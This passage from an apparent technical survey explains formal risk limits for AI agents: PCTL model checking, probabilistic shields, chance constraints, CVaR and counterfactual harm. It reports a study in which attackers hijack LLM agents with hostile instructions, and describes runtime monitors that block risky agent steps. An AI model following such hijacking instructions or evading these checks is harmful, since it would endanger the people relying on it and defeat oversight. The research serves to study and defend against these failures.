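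The nested limit is also much harder to meet with the same numbers. From clear, the robot avoids conflict for T steps with probability 0.99ᵀ, which is exactly 0.99 for one step and 0.9801 for two, so it already fails the nested formula when T is 2. It meets the flat limit of 1 percent for 51 steps. To meet the nested limit for as long, designers would have to cut the chance of entering conflict from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000 per step, or accept a lower outer probability. If the inner formula covered 52 steps instead of three, clear would fail it too, and the robot would violate the nested limit from the start.

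The match with the ex ante target is imperfect. Two robots may make the same choice in the same circumstances, and a pedestrian may step in front of only one of them. Only that robot's run breaks the inner limit, so the result still depends on luck, though at an earlier stage. Designers can reduce the problem by making the agent's choices part of the state. If "crossing at full speed" and "waiting at the kerb" are separate states, a robot that enters the risky one has usually chosen to.

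### Every policy or some policy

A Markov chain describes an agent whose policy is fixed. If the policy has not been chosen, the model has to be a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent's actions affect the probabilities. Each policy then has its own probability of harm.

Suppose the robot can drive fast or slowly when the way is clear. Driving fast leads to conflict with probability 0.01, as before, and driving slowly with probability 0.002. In conflict, the robot can brake, which leads to harm with probability 0.02, or push on, which leads to harm with probability 0.1. If no harm occurs, it returns to clear. Over three steps from clear, driving fast and pushing on is the most dangerous policy, with a 0.00199 probability of harm. Driving slowly and braking is the safest, with a probability of 0.00008. The earlier policy of driving fast and braking has a probability of 0.000398.

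With a threshold of 0.001, some policies satisfy the limit and others don't. Under the usual meaning of PCTL for an MDP, P≤0.001[F≤3 harm] is true only if every policy satisfies it, so here it is false. This is the right test if designers don't trust the agent, or if its policy keeps changing as it learns. Designers can also check whether at least one policy satisfies the limit. If even the safest policy exceeds ε, training can't produce a compliant agent, and they have to change the robot, the task or the threshold. Finding the most useful policy within the limit is a further problem, which planners treat as optimisation under a chance constraint.

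Nested formulas need care here because each P operator separately covers all policies. At conflict, the inner formula concerns the worst thing the robot could do next, which carries a three-step risk of about 0.10, even if the robot's actual policy is to brake.

A program called a model checker does these calculations. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker developed PRISM, a widely used model checker. The designer describes the states, actions and probabilities in PRISM's modelling language and adds a formula, which PRISM evaluates from the inside out. For the nested limit, it first finds every state that satisfies P≤0.01[F≤3 harm], then treats those states as having an ordinary label when it evaluates the outer operator.

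For a horizon of T steps, the program applies the recursion T times, as in the table above. In an MDP, it takes the largest or smallest value over the available actions at each step, depending on whether the limit must hold for every policy or at least one. Without a horizon, it can repeat the recursion until the values settle, or solve a set of linear equations or inequalities. Designers can leave out the threshold and ask for the probability itself, which shows how far a policy is from the limit.

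The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The number of states grows very fast because the model needs one for every combination of, for example, the positions of three moving vehicles. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the parcel's address.

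### Shields that block risky actions

A model checker can examine a policy before anyone uses it. A *shield* uses the same probabilities while the agent is acting and blocks actions that are too risky. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error and may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them.

The early shields blocked every action that could ever lead to harm. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced this ban with a probabilistic rule, and their conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, followed in 2020. For each action a, a model checker computes v(a), the smallest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield allows the action if

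δ · v(a) ≤ v(safest action),

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would leave the agent with no allowed action. But a relative rule doesn't limit the risk itself. If the safest action carries a risk of 30 percent, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 60 percent. The same shield blocks every action that carries any risk, however small, when the safest action carries none.

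They tested the shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, counting capture by a ghost as the harm. The full model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects reduced it to about 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and treated the ghosts separately. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning agent won 84 percent of its training games with the shield and 4 percent without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead did not keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

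Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield with a fixed threshold. It allows an action if, afterwards, the agent could still keep the probability of harm within h steps at or below ε. They tried it with h set to 20 on a simulated drone that delivers parcels between buildings in gusty wind. A lower ε led to fewer crashes in training. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 than with no shield or with ε at 0. Setting ε to 0 forced the drone to take a long detour.

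This rule can still let an agent break the overall limit, as their example shows. At each of four stages, an agent can take a safe action A or an action B that causes harm with probability 0.1. The limit is a 10 percent probability of harm over all four stages. At the first stage the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and keep the total at 10 percent. If the first B causes no harm, the shield allows B again at the second stage for the same reason. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that takes B every time, even though that agent's probability of causing harm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

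*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both keep the agent within the limit and avoid interfering with policies that already comply in every MDP. The proof uses a five-state example, which can be retold with a robot. A depot sends the robot to a north street or a south street with equal probability. In either street, the robot can wait, which is safe, or barge through, which certainly injures someone. With a threshold of 0.5, a policy of barging in only one of the streets complies, but barging in both makes harm certain. When the robot is about to barge in the north, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the south. If the shield allows barging in both streets, it permits the policy that always causes harm, and if it blocks barging in either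 street, it interferes with a policy that complied.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep risk within the limit while allowing as many of the agent's choices as possible. Such a shield in effect fixes in advance where the robot may take risks, for example by letting it barge in the north but not in the south. They compared these shields with older ones in four simulated tasks. In a power-management task with a 1 percent limit, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 48 percent. A variant of the shield from Jansen and colleagues left this figure unchanged, while a new shield built from logged choices reduced it to 1 percent. In the larger of two drone tasks, with a 20 percent limit, a shield that allowed no avoidable risk let through 16 percent of such an agent's choices. The new shield let through 74 percent, and the agent's risk was exactly 20 percent.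 A reward-seeking agent will probably use most of the risk that a permissive shield allows, so ε should be a risk that designers would accept in full.

Another solution is to keep an account of the risk along the run. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a violation budget equal to the threshold. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next. A harmful state always costs 1, and the average over the possible next states must not exceed the present budget. In the example with four stages, the agent starts with 0.1. If it takes B and then has a budget v left, the rule requires

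0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1,

so v has to be 0, and the shield blocks B from then on. The agent can take the risk once, which is what the limit intended.

They prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the impossibility result because their shield receives more information. Before it leaves the depot, the robot has to divide its budget of 0.5 between the two streets. It can assign 1 to the north and 0 to the south, or the reverse, so it also sets a budget for the street it will never see.

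### When nobody knows the probabilities

PCTL requires a model in which every probability is a known number. The three-state example stipulates that conflict leads to harm with probability 0.02, but a real designer would have to estimate that number from data. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, also depends on knowing the probabilities that matter for safety.

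The usual remedy is to replace each number with a range and check the limit against the worst case. Suppose the data show only that the robot enters conflict with a probability between 0.008 and 0.013, and that conflict leads to harm with a probability between 0.015 and 0.03. In the worst case, the probability of harm within three steps from clear is 0.000775, almost twice the earlier figure. With a threshold of 0.0005, the robot would pass the check using the single estimates but fail it using the ranges.

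Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields from such ranges. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates could break the limit, while those built from ranges kept it and let the agent earn more reward as the data grew. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99 percent, because an unlucky sample can produce ranges that miss the true values. Designers who report only ε leave out the chance of this happening. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen apply the same idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the work on learned models.

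Ranges help when designers know which states exist and lack only the exact probabilities. An agent that answers mail and places orders through a large language model (LLM) can meet situations that nobody listed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that shields need knowledge of safety dynamics that the environments of LLM agents do not provide. This is a serious objection to using a shield as such an agent's only safeguard, but a weaker one to using PCTL on a coarse model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model by learning a Markov chain from an agent's recorded behaviour, then queries it with PCTL while the agent works.

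Someone also has to translate a requirement from ordinary language into the right formula, and a misplaced horizon or P operator can change the limit a great deal. Language models do not yet seem dependable at this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not PCTL, so the error rate for risk limits could be higher or lower.

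### Comparing an action with its alternatives

A PCTL formula compares a probability with a fixed number, so it cannot compare the probability of harm under one policy with the probability under another. This matters when people are already in danger. Suppose a care robot can give a patient a drug that lowers the probability of death within a day from 0.30 to 0.10. A limit of 0.05 on that probability rules out both giving the drug and withholding it, although most people would want the robot to give it.

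A limit on added risk would have the form

P(harm | π) − P(harm | π₀) ≤ ε,

where π is the robot's policy and π₀ is a baseline, such as doing nothing. With doing nothing as the baseline, giving the drug scores −0.20 and passes easily. HyperPCTL, an extension of PCTL, can express comparisons of this kind. Its formulas can refer to several executions at once and do arithmetic with their probabilities, and a version for MDPs can also refer to several policies. Its best-known uses are in computer security, where a designer may require that an outsider sees a given output with the same probability whatever the secret password is.

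The extra power makes checking much harder. For MDPs, no algorithm can decide every HyperPCTL formula if policies may use memory and randomness. The problem becomes decidable if each policy must always choose the same action in the same state. Some shields make a simpler comparison outside the logic. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available, and Heck and colleagues define an "incurred risk" that adds up how much riskier an agent's choices have been than the safest possible ones.

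The result depends on the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, giving the drug reduces the risk, but compared with calling a doctor who could cut the risk to 0.02, it adds 8 percentage points. Even with an agreed baseline, HyperPCTL compares only probabilities, so if a patient dies after taking the drug, the formula doesn't determine whether that patient would have survived without it. If harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, identifying it also requires a causal model.

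### Signals that vary continuously

In PCTL, labels are true or false and time passes in whole steps. A robot's speed and its distance from a pedestrian vary continuously, and a model that samples them once a second can miss a collision between two samples. Signal Temporal Logic handles these quantities directly, with formulas such as "for the next ten seconds, the distance stays above half a metre". It can also measure by how much a run meets or misses the requirement, so passing someone at 51 centimetres counts as closer to a violation than passing at two metres. Its basic form has no probability operator, so designers who want a threshold ε have to add such an operator or translate the requirement into another logic. For self-driving cars, Wang and colleagues translate part of Signal Temporal Logic into CTL and then compute the probability on their learned Markov chain.

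## How do chance constraints build the limit into planning?

Designers can use a model checker to find out whether a delivery robot's policy keeps its risk within a limit. Many policies may do so, including the policy of never leaving the garage, and the designers still have to find the most useful one. If V is the value of a run, such as the money the robot earns on it, the problem is

maximise E[V | π] subject to P(H | π) ≤ ε.

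Here π is the policy, H is the harm event, and E[V | π] is the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible runs. The condition on P(H | π) is a *chance constraint*.

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) proposed the method for industrial planning over time, where planners need rules for making later decisions as events unfold. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes a chance constraint as a compromise, because a requirement that must hold in every possible case can be too costly or even impossible to meet.

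### The same limit as in PCTL

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) traces chance constraints in MDPs back to work by Rossman in 1977. With a chance constraint, the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose probability of failure is at most a threshold ε. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) adds a horizon T, so the limit applies to the probability of failing at some point within T steps. If failure means harm, this is the same condition as the PCTL formula P≤ε[F≤T harm].

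The earlier robot can drive fast or slowly, and can brake or push on. A limit of 0.001 over three steps excludes only the combination of driving fast and pushing on. If speed on a clear road earns the money, the best remaining combination is driving fast and braking. Its risk is five times that of driving slowly and braking, but a chance constraint does not reward staying further below ε.

Designers can also set several limits at once, for example that the robot delivers the parcel with probability at least 0.95 and harms someone with probability at most 0.01. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether any policy meets all the limits and, if so, constructs one. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

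### A limit on the expected number of harms

A *constrained MDP* limits an average instead of a probability. Designers assign a cost to each action in each state, and the expected total cost of a run must be at most some number d. Suppose the cost is K, the number of people harmed. K is at least 1 in every run where anyone is harmed, so its average can't be smaller than the probability of such a run:

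P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K].

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which states that the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a level a is at most its mean divided by a. If the expected number of people harmed is at most 0.01, so is the probability that anybody is harmed.

A plan can satisfy a chance constraint and still exceed the same numerical limit on the expected number of victims. Suppose one robot has a 1 percent chance of injuring one pedestrian, and another, which carries a gas cylinder, has a 1 percent chance of a leak that injures 1,000 people. Both satisfy a chance constraint of 0.01, but the expected number of victims is 0.01 for the first robot and 10 for the second. To meet a limit of 0.01 expected victims, the second robot's chance of a leak could be at most 1 in 100,000.

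The two kinds of limit coincide if harm can count only once in a run. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), on a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle, assigns a cost of 1 when the system enters the failure state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. This makes planning much easier, because a planner who knows the transition probabilities can solve a constrained MDP by linear programming, a fast, standard method.

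Planning gets harder when the harm event is a total exceeding some level, such as a purchasing agent losing more than £1,000 in a month. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that such a constraint depends on the whole run and generally breaks the structure that linear programming needs. In other chance-constrained problems, planners often rely on random samples, and they need many more of them when the threshold is small. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a general formula for how many samples are enough. With 200 decision variables, a permitted risk of 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, it gives 285,063 samples. Lowering the permitted risk to one in a million raises this to about 6.5 billion.

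Yu notes that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still have a small chance of a catastrophic run. For example, a limit of 0.01 expected victims allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring 1,000 people. A chance constraint of 0.01 on "anyone is harmed" gives weaker protection here, because it allows the same accident with a probability of 1 in 100. A chance constraint protects better against disasters if designers give the disaster its own harm event and threshold, such as one in a million for injuring 100 people or more. The limit on expected victims guarantees only that the probability of that event is at most 1 in 10,000 (0.01 divided by 100).

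The usual fix is a tail-risk measure, which averages over only the worst runs. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) compares a chance constraint with a limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average harm in a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the worst 1 percent of runs, the ordinary robot injures one person on average and the robot with the gas cylinder injures 1,000, so a CVaR limit of one injured person allows the first and excludes the second. CVaR is also easier to optimise. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that planners can replace a chance constraint with a suitable CVaR limit, which is convex under the right conditions. This limit never admits a plan that breaks the original constraint, though it may reject some plans that comply. The drawback, as Yu points out, is that planners have to estimate harm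 in the worst runs, where data are scarcest.

### A policy that rolls a die

Suppose the robot has a careful route, with a harm probability of 0.002 and a value of 10, and a fast route, with a harm probability of 0.05 and a value of 14. The limit is 0.01. Only the careful route complies, but the robot may also choose at random. If it takes the fast route with probability q, the constraint is

0.002(1 − q) + 0.05q ≤ 0.01,

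which allows q to be as high as 1/6.

| Policy | Probability of harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.002 | 10 |
| Fast if a die shows six | 0.01 | 10.67 |
| Always fast | 0.05 | 14 |

The best policy under the chance constraint is to roll a die before each trip and take the fast route only on a six. The policy's overall risk is exactly 0.01, but on one trip in six the robot takes the fast route, which carries five times the permitted risk.

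Randomisation is a normal feature of such problems. Etessami and colleagues point out that a controller can achieve any weighted average of its actions' results by choosing among them at random, and that some combinations of limits can be met only in this way. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), under certain conditions a problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that randomises between two actions in at most one state.

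Whether using the die is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. A city that wants to cap total injuries may not object. Over 6,000 trips, the robot would make about 5,000 careful ones, with 10 expected injuries, and 1,000 fast ones, with 50. The total of 60 is what 6,000 trips at the limit would produce. But if the limit is supposed to stop the robot from taking an action it knows is too dangerous, the policy fails. An ex ante limit applies to the risk given what the robot knows when it acts, and by then it knows the result of the roll. Rolling a six also doesn't justify the extra risk, because it doesn't make the parcel more urgent.

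Other papers raise similar objections to randomised policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that in fields such as medicine, people often prefer a somewhat worse deterministic policy to the best randomised one.

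Designers can require the limit to hold after the random draw as well. The robot must then always take the careful route. It loses 0.67 of expected value and uses only a fifth of the permitted risk, but expected injuries over 6,000 trips fall from 60 to 12. Finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard for most of the usual constraints, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, but the 2024 paper gives an efficient way to find nearly optimal policies.

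Preventing the agent from randomising its choices doesn't solve the whole problem, because the world is random too. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 percent chance of containing rocks, which would cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The average is still 5, so the optimal policy, without any randomising, is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor indicates. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

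Their solution applies the limit again at every point in the run, counting both the expected damage so far and the damage still to come. They prove that if any policy meets this stricter requirement, one of the best policies involves no randomness.

For some agents this requirement is too strict. In the earlier three-state model, a robot with somebody in its path has about a 2 percent probability of causing harm within three steps even if it brakes. A limit of 1 percent at every point would therefore rule out any trip on which a pedestrian might step out. A milder rule would require the robot to stay within the limit whenever some available action allows it, and to take the safest action otherwise. This rule would still exclude the fast route after a six and tunnel A after a bad reading, but it would let the robot drive out and brake when it has to.

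### The limit as a price on harm

Planners often solve a constrained problem by turning the constraint into a charge. They choose a number λ ≥ 0, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and maximise

E[V | π] − λ · (P(H | π) − ε).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of harm probability. If λ is too low, the best policy exceeds the limit, and the planner raises λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the planner lowers λ. In the example, the two routes score equally when the extra value of the fast one equals the penalty for its extra risk, so 14 − 10 = λ · (0.05 − 0.002), which gives λ ≈ 83. The robot always takes the fast route when λ is below this value and the careful route when λ is above it. At exactly this value, both routes are equally good, and the limit determines how often the robot may take the fast one.

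The multiplier has the same effect on the plan as a penalty for harm. Designers can set a penalty by judging how bad an injury is, but the multiplier depends on ε and on how much the robot could gain by taking more risk. If the fast route were worth 34 instead of 14, the same limit would imply a multiplier of 500.

If the values are in pounds, the limit of 0.01 leads to the same choice as pricing an injury at about £83. With a penalty of £100,000, the expected penalty on the careful route would be £200, against earnings of £10, so the robot would stay in its garage. A chance constraint can therefore be less strict than a penalty, because it caps the risk but doesn't weigh the risk below the cap against the value of the delivery.

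Operations researchers have long criticised chance constraints for related reasons. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares them with models that include the cost of correcting failures. It distinguishes mathematical from economic equivalence between the two, and concludes that chance-constrained programming is seriously deficient as a modelling technique. *Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning in large MDPs, argues that a fixed ε is too rigid because mission designers accept a higher probability of failure for a much larger reward. It lets the permitted risk rise with the expected reward, but more slowly as the reward grows. This may suit a mission that puts its own equipment at risk, but for a delivery robot it would let the owner's profit determine how much danger pedestrians face.

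Machine learning methods adjust λ during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how an earlier method, Safe RLHF, does this for language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the helpfulness score minus λ times the amount by which the harm score exceeds its limit. The limit applies to the average harm score, so it is an expected-cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds the probability that training produces a model whose average harm score meets the limit. This doesn't bound the chance that a given answer does harm.

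### When no policy complies

Suppose the limit in the example were 0.001. Even the careful route, with a risk of 0.002, would exceed it. The multiplier method would then keep raising λ, because the risk would stay above the limit however large λ became. The robot would always take the careful route, and someone who saw only its behaviour might not notice that its risk was twice the limit. Chow and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit.

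An algorithm can also report the failure. Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved" if it can't certify any policy. Because it uses cautious estimates and a safety margin, this result may only mean that it needs more data. The agent still has to do something in the meantime, so Yu recommends that tests of planners report which policy takes over when no candidate satisfies the constraint.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that stopping, the obvious fallback, can be dangerous. If a car is heading for an obstacle, an AI system that refuses to steer can cause the crash. Their guardrail for LLM agents learns to predict which actions will lead to failure and replaces them with safer ones. It uses a hard limit, with no permitted probability of failure. In some states every possible action eventually leads to failure, but a fallback policy can still look for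 the least bad one. The specification should therefore name the fallback as well as ε, and designers should check how risky the fallback is in the states where the agent will need it.

### Training and steering language models under a limit

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared Safe RLHF, which limits average harm, with constraints on the whole distribution of harm scores, using the small language model Qwen2.5-3B. With a constraint weighted like CVaR, 97 percent of answers were judged safe, against 93 percent with Safe RLHF. The average harm score was somewhat worse and the scores in the tail were better, as expected when a constraint covers only the worst cases. But the model that judged safety had also supplied the harm scores in training. On unfamiliar hostile prompts, a separate judge preferred the CVaR-weighted model's answer in 29 percent of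 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25 percent, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, applied a chance constraint to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They first trained three models on 5,000 safe answers and then fine-tuned them on task data of which half consisted of harmful questions and answers. The constraint compared each model with its earlier, safety-trained version. On at most 5 percent of the safety examples could the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the safe answer, rise by more than 0.1. They then asked 700 new harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B on two of the three tasks were:

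| Task | Model | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a text | Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% |
| | Fine-tuned without constraint | 54.6% | 97.3% |
| | Fine-tuned with constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| | Fine-tuned without constraint | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| | Fine-tuned with constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

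The constraint prevented nearly all of the added harm. It reduced performance only slightly on the easy task, but in mathematics it removed most of the gain in accuracy. The 5 percent limit applies to how often the model gets worse on the safety examples, not to how often it gives harmful answers overall. The model was already giving harmful answers to a third of the test questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful answers was about 79 percent before fine-tuning and stayed there with the constraint.

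The experiment also shows how close a chance constraint can come to a limit on an average. Gradient-based training can't use a count of violations, because the count jumps when an example crosses the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replaced the count with a function that, at their settings, equals 10d when the loss rises by d and 0 when it falls. Training kept the average of this function at or below 0.05, so the average rise in loss, counting improvements as zero, had to be at most 0.005. By Markov's inequality, at most 5 percent of the examples can then have a rise above 0.1. This strict limit on the average in effect enforced the chance constraint, and improvements on easy examples could not offset failures on others.

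A limit can also steer an agent without retraining it. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step of an LLM agent before it takes effect. The system samples several possible results of the step, scores how dangerous they are, and averages the worst scores, with more weight on the more dangerous results. If this average exceeds what is left of a risk budget for the whole task, the system rejects the step and the agent tries another. After a set number of failed attempts, for example three, the system gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

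Pan and colleagues tested the system on agents that attackers tried to hijack with hostile instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model and the instructions placed directly in the prompt, the attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time without a defence and 48 percent with the full system. Replacing the tail measure with an ordinary average raised the success rate to 78 percent, close to the 81 percent found with no budget. Because only one component changed, this is stronger evidence for attending to the tail than a comparison between unrelated methods. The full system did not make the agent less useful, since it completed 95 percent of its tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 92 percent without a defence. But the budget is measured in points on a danger scale that the designers made up, so meeting it does not keep the probability of harm below any particular ε.

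## How can harm be measured by amount as well as probability?

A limit of 1 percent on the probability that a delivery robot injures somebody allows a 1 percent chance of a bruise and equally a 1 percent chance of a death. Designers can define a separate harm event for each kind of injury, each with its own threshold. They then have to set dozens of limits, and none of these determines whether a small rise in the risk of a fracture is worth a large fall in the risk of a bruise. The usual alternative is to assign an amount of harm to every outcome and limit the average. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and harm hᵢ, then

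expected harm = Σ pᵢ · hᵢ.

Suppose a bruise counts as 1 unit of harm, a broken wrist as 50 and a death as 10,000. On each trip, the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of bruising someone, a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking someone's wrist and a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives 0.01, 0.005 and 0.01 units, so the expected harm of a trip is 0.025 units.

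*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) measures the frequency and amount of harm separately. The *harm rate* is the probability that an action turns out worse for a person than the alternative would have, and the *harm value* is the average loss from such cases. In the paper's example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30 points, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Using surgery only at the first stage gives 29 points and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

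### Harm compared with what?

A care robot harms a patient only if it makes things worse than some baseline. A terminally ill patient has a low utility whatever the robot does, so low utility alone does not show that the robot caused harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a diner who leaves no tip. Many people would say that the diner harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The waiter receives the same amount in both cases, so the difference must come from the baseline. Without a baseline, every failure to benefit somebody would count as harm.

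The baseline can be an action the agent might have taken or a level of well-being the person could expect. The choice of baseline affects which agents comply with a limit.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start, like Bowen, from the view that harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. To make this precise, they choose a *default action* ā for comparison, such as giving no treatment or following the clinical guidelines. If U(a) is a person's utility after action a, and U(ā) is what the same person would have had after the default, the harm is

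h = max(0, U(ā) − U(a)).

This uses *but-for causation*, meaning that the action caused the loss if the loss would not have occurred without it. Expected harm is the average of h over everything the agent doesn't know about the person.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Treatment 1 therefore has a survival rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as Treatment 2. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the two treatments have the same expected utility.

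If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills the 20 percent of patients who are allergic to it. If the allergy is independent of resistance to the disease, half of them would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments. Treatment 1 achieves it with a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 with a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, whereas doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically favour treatment 1. To reproduce that preference, they have the agent maximise

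U − λh,

where λ is its *harm aversion*. Such an agent accepts one extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever the market does. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, however heavy the penalty, because Alice would still be exposed to the market. It scales the investment up or down, or cancels it. If harm is measured against leaving the investment alone, the trade does no harm, and a sufficiently harm-averse agent chooses it.

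But the agent is "sufficiently" harm-averse only when λ is at least about 12. Below that, it multiplies Alice's investment by 20 because the expected gain is so large, even though the expected harm is about $158. Limiting expected harm to $10 would hold the multiplier to about 2.2.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an objective based only on actions and outcomes cannot replace this kind of counterfactual reasoning. Under mild conditions, some change in the environment will make an agent with such an objective choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. The proof does not show that such a change is likely.

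### A default utility

But-for causation gives odd results when something else was about to cause the same loss. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to tell a refugee camp from a nearby rebel camp. The rebels are about to kill all the refugees, but the drone bombs the refugees first by mistake. They would have died anyway, so on the but-for test the drone did them no harm.

Halpern's definition of *actual causation* avoids this by holding fixed some of what actually happened. The rebels did not kill the refugees. If we hold that fixed, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues can get the same result by ignoring the action's effect on what third parties do. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller tailor the result by choosing which effects to ignore.

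In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, the baseline is a *default utility* d, which depends on the situation. If an action causes an outcome with utility u, and an alternative would have given u′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u).

The shortfall is therefore measured from the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest shortfall. Suppose the customary tip is $20 but a diner has only $5 in cash. Leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, and leaving $5 does no harm. A diner with $30 does no harm by leaving $20, although $30 would be better for the waiter.

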